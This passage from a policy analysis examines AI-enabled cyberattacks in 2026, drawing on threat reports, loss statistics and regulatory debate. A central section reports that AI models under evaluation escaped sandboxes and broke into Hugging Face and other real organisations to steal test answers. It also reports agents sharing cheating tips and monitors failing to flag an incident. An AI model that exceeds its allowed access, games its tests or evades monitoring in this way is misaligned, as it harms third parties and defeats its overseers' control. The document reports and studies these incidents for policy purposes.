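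Another result fits the experiments better. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. One would expect a gap this small if AI helps novices most, although nobody knows how many techniques the novices could have used without it.

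The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. The group differed from them in its harness, which let Claude link those techniques into a whole attack. A safeguard that judges each request separately could easily miss such a group.

### A Russian spy group and a criminal collective

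Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes attackers who had gone well beyond preparation. One was an espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

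The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its agents also checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt any that had been detected. The human operators directed the break-ins but otherwise mainly improved the agents' instructions. Defenders usually gain time when they learn to recognise a piece of malware, because the attacker has to write a new one. Anthropic argues that AI could remove most of that advantage.

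The second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. In one attack, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which work like temporary passwords, from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all of this work. The attackers typically gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and often did not understand the systems they were stealing from.

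ShinyHunters was already known for thefts on this scale, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals searched the internet for weak points in much the same way before AI. The affiliates might have broken into many of the same companies without Claude, though probably more slowly or with more people.

None of Anthropic's cyber cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic credits its safeguards for this, but it can report only the misuse it found. A rule covering only the most capable models would have stopped none of these attacks, which counts against regulating only those models. However, we would also expect this pattern if restrictions on the most capable models work.

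A Russian-speaking hacker attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get past those restrictions and reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed. The hacker presumably expected the model to be noticeably better than those already available, which is indirect evidence that frontier models carry some marginal risk.

Several attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. A political activist who attacked European parties and media ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Identity checks on new customers would not have stopped the use of stolen keys, but Anthropic could still detect the activity and cut it off.

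### Attacks that AI ran alone

People still chose the targets in the cases Anthropic described. In September 2026, Google reported that a criminal had used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a theft of thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

Two months later, Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches widely used software for new patches. When one appears, the system identifies the flaw it fixes, writes an exploit and attacks, all without human approval. Stolen data on the hackers' server suggested they had targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education.

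This makes the international assessment of February 2026 out of date for deliberate attacks as well as accidental ones. The assessment had found no reports of a fully autonomous attack in the real world. People still built the system and gave it access to AI models, but they no longer had to approve each break-in, so the number of attacks depended much less on how many skilled hackers were available.

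The system attacks people who have not yet installed a patch. Faster patching would protect them, as critics of model regulation would expect, but only if they can install patches before the automated exploits arrive. The system used both frontier models and models running on the hackers' own computers, so a rule on closed models might have made it less capable but would not have shut it down.

The attacks were also easy to notice. Google's researchers found that such tools leave obvious traces because they sacrifice stealth for speed. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

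### How far to trust the reports

Threat reports could understate or overstate what attackers do with AI. They cover only attackers who were caught, and careful hackers and users of open-weight models are less likely to be caught, so the reports may miss the most dangerous activity. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report were the "most notable and novel" it had found, so treating them as typical would overestimate what most attackers do with AI.

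The publishers also have a commercial interest in these reports. On the day Google reported the fully automated attack, it released *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes its AI security product. Anthropic ended its account of the espionage campaign by urging security teams to try AI for defence. But a company that admits spies used its product risks embarrassment and stricter regulation, which gives it some reason to play such cases down.

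Independent confirmation is fairly rare. By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 289 cases, of which 57, about 20%, were reported by two or more independent publishers. The catalogue grades 146 cases as "confirmed", but a case can get that grade based solely on a statement from the company that runs the model. The grade also shows only that the attacker used AI, not that AI made a difference.

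The catalogue supports the claim that the role of AI has changed. AI itself carried out at least part of the attack in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Some of this rise may come from publishers' growing interest in agents. But most of it is likely to be real, because an attack carried out by AI would have been big news in 2024, and companies would probably have reported one if they had seen it.

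Some of the best evidence from outside the AI companies comes from attackers' own computers. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed records of what hackers had typed into Claude Code, Gemini and other AI tools. Biasini works for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, a technology company. Cisco sells security products, but its researchers did not have to rely on AI companies' accounts of their own users. The records show that attackers use several companies' models, so the problem is not limited to Anthropic.

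In July 2026, Microsoft described one of the methods used by the Russian group in Anthropic's September report. This supports Anthropic's account of the attacks, but not necessarily its account of how much Claude contributed. In December, Microsoft linked an AI attack tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the intruder reached subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes.

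Independent sources confirm that criminals and states use AI, and that AI agents now do some of the work of breaking in, but not how much worse the attacks are as a result. To measure that, someone would have to compare them with attacks by the same hackers on the same victims without AI, which nobody has observed. Anthropic's statement that a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is therefore an expert opinion.

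Account bans could provide a rough comparison of a group's attacks before and after it loses access to a model. If the attacks slow down for months after a company bans the group, the model was probably giving it a lot of help that it could not easily replace. If the group is back at full speed within a week, either the model mattered little or the group quickly found another one. Security firms that track the group could measure the difference, which would also help show how much harm a rule on access to models could prevent.

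## Break-ins by AI agents during company tests

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own models had broken into real organisations during tests. The spies and criminals in the threat reports attacked deliberately, whereas the testers had wanted attacks only on practice targets. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies, and Anthropic changed its explanation within two months.

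### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

News accounts differ on whose models broke into Hugging Face. In December, Johnson wrote that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had, but both companies' statements contradict this. OpenAI attributes the intrusion to two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also attributes the breach to OpenAI's models, and adds that the organisations Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. Hugging Face, however, detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's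 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The models were working in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and from 8 July they got online by exploiting a zero-day in it, a flaw its developers didn't know about. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, found some of its users' passwords exposed on the internet, and got further into its systems by using those passwords and exploiting security flaws.

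Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems, copied passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one foothold to administrator access in under 13 hours. They also altered a private repository, but the change never went into a release. Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face had defenders. Its security team and its own AI agents stopped the attack, but only after the intruders had gained administrator access and copied data.

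OpenAI concluded that a rare combination of circumstances had led the models to behave in a misaligned way, meaning against their developer's intentions. Some test tasks may have been impossible, the models kept trying for a long time, and they exchanged tips through an improvised message board. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, which suggests that the agents cheated mainly when they could not do the work. OpenAI also found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems had increased during training, which had sometimes rewarded this behavior.

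A warning had come on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service, so it took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents got onto the internet the next day through a different flaw.

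### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic reported three incidents in July and a fourth in September. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The security company Irregular, which also evaluated GPT-6 Astra, had built the exercises. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

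| Model | What it reached | Known harm | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took passwords and user data, deleted records | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, a public source of Python software, and then a security company's database | 15 real systems ran its malicious package | Decided it was in a simulation and continued |
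| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke into the application | Stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | No worse than the other three, on a first assessment | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked a real organisation, or about one run in 23,500. A later search of roughly 481 million records found no other case as serious. Such break-ins are therefore rare, but a company that runs this many tests should expect rare failures to occur.

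In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now blames the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their "biased reasoning", in which they explained away evidence that their targets were real.

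The evidence for the new explanation is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

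Anthropic had also taken some comfort in July that its newest model had stopped by itself. That may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most reruns. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is an improvement if it carries over to real networks, but 30% is still far too high for a model that might find an open connection.

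### Meta, Google and the doubtful cases

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Four leading developers had such accidents within a few months, so one company's carelessness cannot explain them all. A shared supplier may explain some of them. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the internet through a configuration error in one of Irregular's exercises, where a fictional target again shared its name with a real website.

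Careful configuration would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Some later reports of "hacking" describe much less serious incidents than the Hugging Face breach and should be counted separately from it. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found two crude break-in attempts, both unsuccessful, and no sign that the agents had obtained anything that was not already public. Australia's prime minister said in September that an OpenAI agent had got around blocks on a government health portal to reach non-public files. But Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked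 Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the site's own code may have directed visitors to those files.

### Harm without an attacker

The cyber-risk argument for regulating AI originally assumed a malicious user. Uplift is the help a model gives that user, and safeguards such as account bans are meant to stop them. Neither idea applies well when a developer's own model attacks a third party during a test.

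However, the testers had asked the models to hack, and had switched off safeguards to measure their full abilities. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In OpenAI's early experiments, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack off-limits systems when run with the harness and instructions that customers get. The incidents are therefore better evidence of danger in tests than in products.

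The problem may also affect ordinary users. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. This is one allegation of a trivial harm, but the user had not asked the agent to hack anything.

Rules to prevent accidents are also less open to the critics' main objection to rules on models, that criminals will switch to open-weight ones. A developer cannot avoid a rule on its own tests as easily as a criminal can switch models, because the government knows who the developer is and can inspect its sandbox. The share of harm that a rule would avert (e in the earlier formula) could therefore be much higher for accidents than for crime. Requiring developers to seal their test environments properly also takes no tools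 away from defenders.

However, the known harm from these accidents is small compared with that from NotPetya, so they justify only fairly light rules unless worse accidents are likely. A rule requiring more testing could also backfire, because these break-ins happened during the kind of pre-release tests that governments want developers to run on dangerous models. A testing requirement should therefore come with containment standards.

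### Uncontainable models or careless people

The incidents may show that developers cannot reliably contain models with these skills. OpenAI's case is the best evidence for this. After finding that agents had broken through part of its sandbox, the company repaired the damage but lost control again within about a day. Monitoring may also fail when a model is persuasive. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at stake.

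Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told the House Oversight Committee on 2 December that the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions". He said that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs, and that the law can require them to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they do not.

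Chilson's reading fits Anthropic's four incidents well. Someone left a connection open, nobody checked it, and the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. His reading also explains part of OpenAI's case, since many test environments shared the same credentials and staff let a suspicious test continue. It is less convincing about the zero-days, because a company can take reasonable care and still miss a flaw that its supplier doesn't know about. As models get better at finding such flaws, the same standard of care will prevent fewer escapes.

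The two readings support different rules. If the models are too capable to contain reliably, a rule that starts at release comes too late, because the danger begins when the developer first runs the model. Governments would need to set containment standards for the tests, perhaps with outside inspection, and might want the power to stop a test or shut down a model. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that one bill would provide that power. If careless people are the problem, ordinary liability and existing regulators may be enough. Chilson wants more aggressive action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

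Liability works only if the victim knows about the break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed theirs, so they could not have sued unless Anthropic had told them. So even on Chilson's reading, there is a good case for a duty to report incidents. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, took a stricter view at the same hearing, saying that companies could not excuse themselves by calling their models "too strong or unpredictable to control" while leaving gaps in their own systems. That seems right, so the first reading does not excuse developers, because a company that knows it cannot contain a model can choose not to run it.

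### The intent gap in US law

To convict someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, prosecutors must show that the person knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Under Justice Department guidance, they must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. This is simple enough when a criminal directs an agent at a victim, but when an agent attacks a victim nobody chose, there may be no person with the required intent.

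Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawyers disagree about this. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that accounts of the Hugging Face breach would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not base a charge on the Act as it stands.

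Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that only the first company to have such an accident could say it did not know its models might do this, and that after several incidents a repeat would be "knowing". But knowing that a model might break in somewhere is different from knowing that it is breaking into a particular company today. Lawyers usually call the first recklessness, and the Act's rule on access requires more than that.

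Kajunju's point is stronger in a civil suit for negligence, where the victim must show that the developer failed to guard against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that each new incident could make it easier to argue that the next was foreseeable. The gap is therefore mainly in criminal law, although a victim may not want to sue. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police, but its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

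Representative Burlison asked where existing laws fall short, and these cases are a partial answer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which he named as a law that could apply to AI misuse, covers deliberate misuse but probably not accidents like these.

Senator Hawley suggested amending the Act to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack someone. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Bailey doubts the amendment would help, partly because computer crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

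Who could be convicted would depend largely on what Congress put in place of intent. If prosecutors had to prove recklessness, a case over the Hugging Face breach might depend on the decision to let the test continue in June. Recklessness would be harder to prove against Anthropic, which did not know that its tests were connected to the internet. If prosecutors did not have to prove any fault, both companies could be guilty, and so could a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution.

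Criminal liability without fault would also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its four by searching its own records, and a company might not search if it could be prosecuted for whatever it found. Congress could reduce this problem by making it an offence to conceal a break-in and lowering the penalty for companies that report one promptly.

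## Attack statistics, official warnings and forecasts

If AI makes attackers much more productive, total harm should eventually rise. The argument's second premise depends on whether that has happened. Many of the figures people cite come from three annual reports. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) totals the losses that victims report to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools incident records from almost a hundred contributors, including insurers, police forces and forensics firms. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) estimates what a breach costs the organisation that suffers it.

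| Measure | Previous report | Latest report | Is AI's share known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | Partly, where victims mentioned AI |
| Average cost of a breach (IBM) | About $4.5 million | $4.99 million | No |
| Breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability (Verizon) | 20% | 31% | No |
| Breaches involving ransomware (Verizon) | 44% | 48% | No |
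| Median ransom paid (Verizon) | $150,000 | $139,875 | No |
| Median time to fully patch a vulnerability that attackers are known to use (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days | No |

Most of these figures got worse, although ransoms shrank and 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay. IBM, which sells security products, also reports a 56% rise in "AI-driven attacks", led by deepfake impersonations and AI-enabled malware. That percentage means little without a starting point, since it could describe a rise from 2% of breaches to about 3% or from 40% to about 62%.

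### The AI share of reported losses

The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. Victims lost most of that money ($632 million) to investment fraud, in which scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or fake a celebrity's endorsement.

Very little of the AI-related loss reported to the FBI involved hacking. The FBI classes data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked machines) and SIM swaps (thefts of a phone number) as cyber threats. Victims mentioned AI in 144 of the 10,153 complaints in these categories, with losses of about $6.3 million, less than 1% of all AI-related losses. Only 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none of those included a loss. So nearly all the reported AI-related harm was fraud, which a rule aimed at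 models' hacking abilities would do little to prevent.

But victims often have trouble judging whether an attacker used AI. Someone on a video call may notice that the fake chief executive's lips move strangely, but a company whose files have been locked cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the malware. The figures therefore probably understate AI's role in hacking more than its role in fraud. They also cannot show a trend, because the FBI did not track AI-related complaints in earlier years.

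Reported losses were already rising quickly before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. They grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. AI may still have increased losses, because growth might have slowed even more without it, but a moderate effect would be hard to see in these figures. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million in losses, and caused none in 2024, losses would still have risen by 20% in 2025 without it.

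### What the totals leave out

The FBI put 2025 ransomware losses at $32 million. It warns that this figure is artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and because some victims report no amount at all. The omitted costs can be very large. Verizon's review of the year includes a ransomware attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that stopped production for five weeks and caused £1.9 billion in damage.

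The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation built its estimate on the FBI's data, and both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so it seems to have scaled the FBI's figures up for underreporting. The estimate is a useful reminder of how much goes unreported, but is not separate evidence that AI fraud is growing.

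Verizon's data include only attacks that succeeded and that someone noticed and reported, as the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains in an appendix. The 48% figure for ransomware is therefore a share of known breaches. It doesn't measure how many attacks defenders stopped or how likely an organisation is to suffer one.

The sample also changes from year to year. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches for the 2026 edition, its most ever, but it had also recruited more contributors and started collecting data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Nobody can tell from the total how much of the increase came from more breaches and how much from better collection.

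### Break-ins through unpatched software

The rise in exploited vulnerabilities looks like the best statistical evidence for AI's effect, because AI models have become good at finding and exploiting flaws. For the first time in 19 years of Verizon's reports, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities more often than by using stolen passwords. However, the breaches occurred between November 2024 and October 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview.

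Slow patching, which gives attackers more ways in whether or not they use AI, is at least as good an explanation. Verizon examined vulnerabilities that the US government lists as known to be exploited. The median organisation had 16 of them to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and organisations fully fixed only 26%, down from 38%. In a separate set of more than a billion scanning records, 35% of these vulnerabilities were still open four weeks after detection, compared with 27% a year earlier.

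Many of those ways in were old. Verizon also found that 80% of the listed vulnerabilities that attackers tried to exploit almost every day had been in the public catalogue since before 2024. An attacker who can still use a flaw from 2022 has little need for a model that finds new ones. AI may still help with the tedious work of trying old flaws on thousands of machines, but Verizon's figures don't distinguish that help from ordinary automation.

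Attackers clearly use AI for phishing, which made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods of getting into a system in the data on banned accounts that Anthropic shared with Verizon. Yet the share of breaches that started with phishing was 16%, unchanged from the year before. Verizon suggests that better-written emails may not have made attacks on organisations more successful. The number of phishing breaches could still have risen along with all the others, and the data leave out fraud against individuals, where AI may help more.

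Claims about how much AI speeds up attacks go further than the evidence. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known vulnerability "from months to mere hours", but gives no measurements. If this is true, it matters a great deal, because organisations would be exposed for longer before they install a patch. An organisation that takes 43 days to install one is exposed for 13 days if attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, and for 42 days if they need one day. But faster exploits make no difference to the victims of zero-days, and Verizon cites an analysis which found that attackers had used 29% of the listed vulnerabilities before anyone disclosed them.

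### Two numbers that spread

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) put the share of ransomware attacks driven by AI at 80%. Researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management wrote the working paper with staff of Safe Security, which sells security products. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan repeated the figure to its members in *Newsletter #59* (2025). In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in a trade publication article, *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that the figure rested on "comprehensive, real-world data" from 2,800 incidents in 2023 and 2024.

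The figure stood for about six months, until critics attacked the paper at the end of October for citing CISA advisories that never mention AI (Gooding, 2025, *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*). Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that critics found malware projects in the paper that had been inactive for years, and could not work out how the researchers had decided which attacks involved AI. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, wrote that incident responders' records show criminals still getting in through stolen passwords and unpatched devices (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). MIT took the paper offline by 31 October and gave the blog post that promoted it a more neutral title.

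Readers had good reason to doubt the number from the start. In early 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had found state-backed hackers using AI only for routine tasks, so it seemed unlikely that most ransomware gangs already relied on it. The withdrawal does not show that the true share was close to zero, however, and nobody has a good estimate of it. The FBI's 16 complaints out of 3,611 would give 0.4%, but that counts only the victims who noticed AI and mentioned it.

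The second number comes from Verizon, which correctly reported that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. Verizon did not measure how many of the attackers had used AI, but its press release said that these breaches "start with vulnerability exploitation in an AI world". Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) turned this into a claim about "AI-detected vulnerabilities". *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, claimed in its headline that 31% of breaches involved AI-assisted attacks. A legislator who read only the headlines would think that AI was behind almost a third of breaches.

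### What officials have warned of

The official warnings of 2026 are based on what models can do rather than on counts of attacks. In June the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," but gave no figures for attacks or losses. Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) followed with an appeal to Canadian organisations.

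The agencies want companies to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledge that none of this is new, and they do not ask for rules on AI models. The statement supports the claim that the threat is urgent, but it recommends the remedies that critics of model regulation prefer.

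The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) gives the reasons, which are mostly about time. Experts used to take days or weeks to write a working exploit, and the ESRB believes that frontier models can now do it in minutes or hours. Banks test each patch before installing it because a bad patch can cause an outage. If a bank can test 20 critical patches a month and suddenly receives 60 (invented figures), it has to delay 40 of them or install them untested.

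The ESRB also warns that one flaw could hit many banks at once because they share software and suppliers. It expects AI to help defenders too, but only gradually over the next few years, leaving attackers ahead in the meantime. Its case is plausible, but the warning contains no estimate of how likely such a crisis is or what it would cost.

Past losses could not settle the question, because the kind of systemic attack the ESRB fears is rare. If AI doubled the yearly chance of one from 1% to 2%, there would still be an 82% chance of none in the next ten years, so a government that waited to see the change in the statistics could wait decades.

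The European Central Bank asked the large banks it supervises to assess the new threat and draw up an action plan by 31 October 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). In August the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities also told firms and supervisors to act quickly, as Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports. These demands apply to the financial sector rather than to AI developers. As for frontier AI models, the ESRB mainly wants Europe to have access to them, because it fears that institutions without access will fall behind.

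The intelligence agencies may have classified evidence of attacks, which would make their judgement stronger evidence than the published text suggests, but outsiders cannot check this. The five warnings issued in three months are also much weaker evidence than five separate investigations would be, because the authorities read the same test results and the European financial authorities cite each other's work.

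Officials and analysts can also draw very different conclusions from the same period. In an appendix to Verizon's report, US Secret Service staff describe a new era in which attacks are "limited only by the imagination of the algorithms behind them". Verizon's own analysts, who examined the 22,000 breaches, recommend "Refinement, not revolution", though they say their view of AI might be obsolete by the time anyone reads it.

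### Forecasts and risk models

In January 2024 the UK's NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. When the two years were up, Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. The NCSC may well have been right, but it had not said how large the increase would be, and nobody can check whether there was one without knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI.

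The Five Eyes agencies also predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations. That prediction has held up well so far. In November 2026 Google reported an attack that AI ran from start to finish, and on 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its Zero Energy range much sooner than AISI had expected. But the prediction was about capability, and the agencies made no testable forecast of losses.

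Quantitative risk models try to connect the two. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* breaks expected harm into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. Small changes in each can multiply. Suppose AI brings in 20% more attackers, each makes 50% more attempts, and the success rate rises from 10% to 12%, while the damage per success stays the same. Expected losses then rise by a factor of

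1.2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 2.16

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the three increases is really half as large, losses rise by about 51% instead of 116%. Experts have to estimate most of these inputs, so this kind of model is better for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting next year's losses.

Verizon's report contains a more modest model that makes a testable prediction. It uses six years of daily records on about 1,000 vulnerabilities. For each day, the researchers noted how long it had been since anyone had exploited the flaw and whether someone exploited it again in the next 30 days. The chance of renewed attacks fell by about half after 30 days without any, by half again at 90 days, and by half again at around nine months. After a year without attacks, a flaw was no more likely to be attacked than one that nobody had ever exploited.

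Verizon thinks that attackers abandon old flaws because they can maintain only a limited number of exploits. AI could remove that limit. If it does, attackers should return to flaws they had dropped, and the chance that a dropped flaw is attacked again should fall more slowly over time than it used to. Security companies already collect the data needed to check this, so it would be a much better test of AI's effect than asking victims whether they noticed attackers using AI.

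### Why losses have not clearly followed capability

AISI's tests show cyber capability doubling every few months, but losses reported to the FBI grew more slowly from 2023 to 2025 than in the two years before. The simplest explanation is that the statistics lag behind the models. The FBI's figures stop in December 2025 and Verizon's in October 2025, while the models that broke AISI's trend arrived in April 2026. In late 2025, the best models still failed half of the apprentice-level tasks. The published statistics are therefore fairly good evidence that the weaker models of 2023 to 2025 did not cause a large jump in losses, but they cannot show the effect of the 2026 models.

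Figures for 2026 will probably not appear until the spring or summer of 2027. By then, if the NCSC is right, open-weight models may match the best closed models of late 2026. So a government that waits for loss data before restricting a model may find that anyone can download an equivalent.

Successful defence could also explain the gap. More victims may be refusing to pay, and AI companies have closed hundreds of attackers' accounts. The counts leave out failed attacks, so a rise in attempts would not show up if defenders blocked most of them. However, according to the patching figures, organisations were getting slower at fixing known holes in 2025, which counts against this explanation for that year.

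Undercounting lowers the totals, but it hides a rise in harm only if victims report a shrinking share of their losses or if the harm shifts to kinds that nobody measures in money. Espionage is the most likely example of such a shift. The Russian group that stole 300,000 identity records from a North African government did real damage that no table of losses includes.

A lack of skill may also never have held most criminals back. A ransomware gang needs victims who will pay and a way to launder the money, and AI doesn't help much with either. If gangs break into twice as many companies but the share that pays halves, their income stays the same, although the victims still have to rebuild their systems. The crimes that cost Americans the most in 2025 were cryptocurrency investment scams, which took $7.2 billion and required no hacking. The FBI says gangs in Southeast Asia run many of these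 scams with trafficked workers. An ordinary chatbot can supply the cheap labour those gangs lack to keep up the conversations.

Weak models and limits on attackers other than skill seem to best explain the figures up to 2025. For 2026, delay is the most likely reason that no increase has shown up, but only because the data do not exist yet. If the losses are merely delayed, a rule on frontier models could still prevent some of them, but it would prevent few ransomware losses, however capable the models become, if criminals are limited by how few victims pay rather than by skill.

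The figures for 2026 should help tell these explanations apart. If the losses were only delayed, exploited vulnerabilities should account for a larger share of breaches, with many more attacks in the first days after a patch comes out. If attackers are limited by how much money they can make from break-ins, break-ins may rise sharply while ransom income stays flat. If defenders are keeping up with attackers, security companies should see far more attempts without a matching rise in breaches, but the figures will show this only if the companies also publish the number of attempts.

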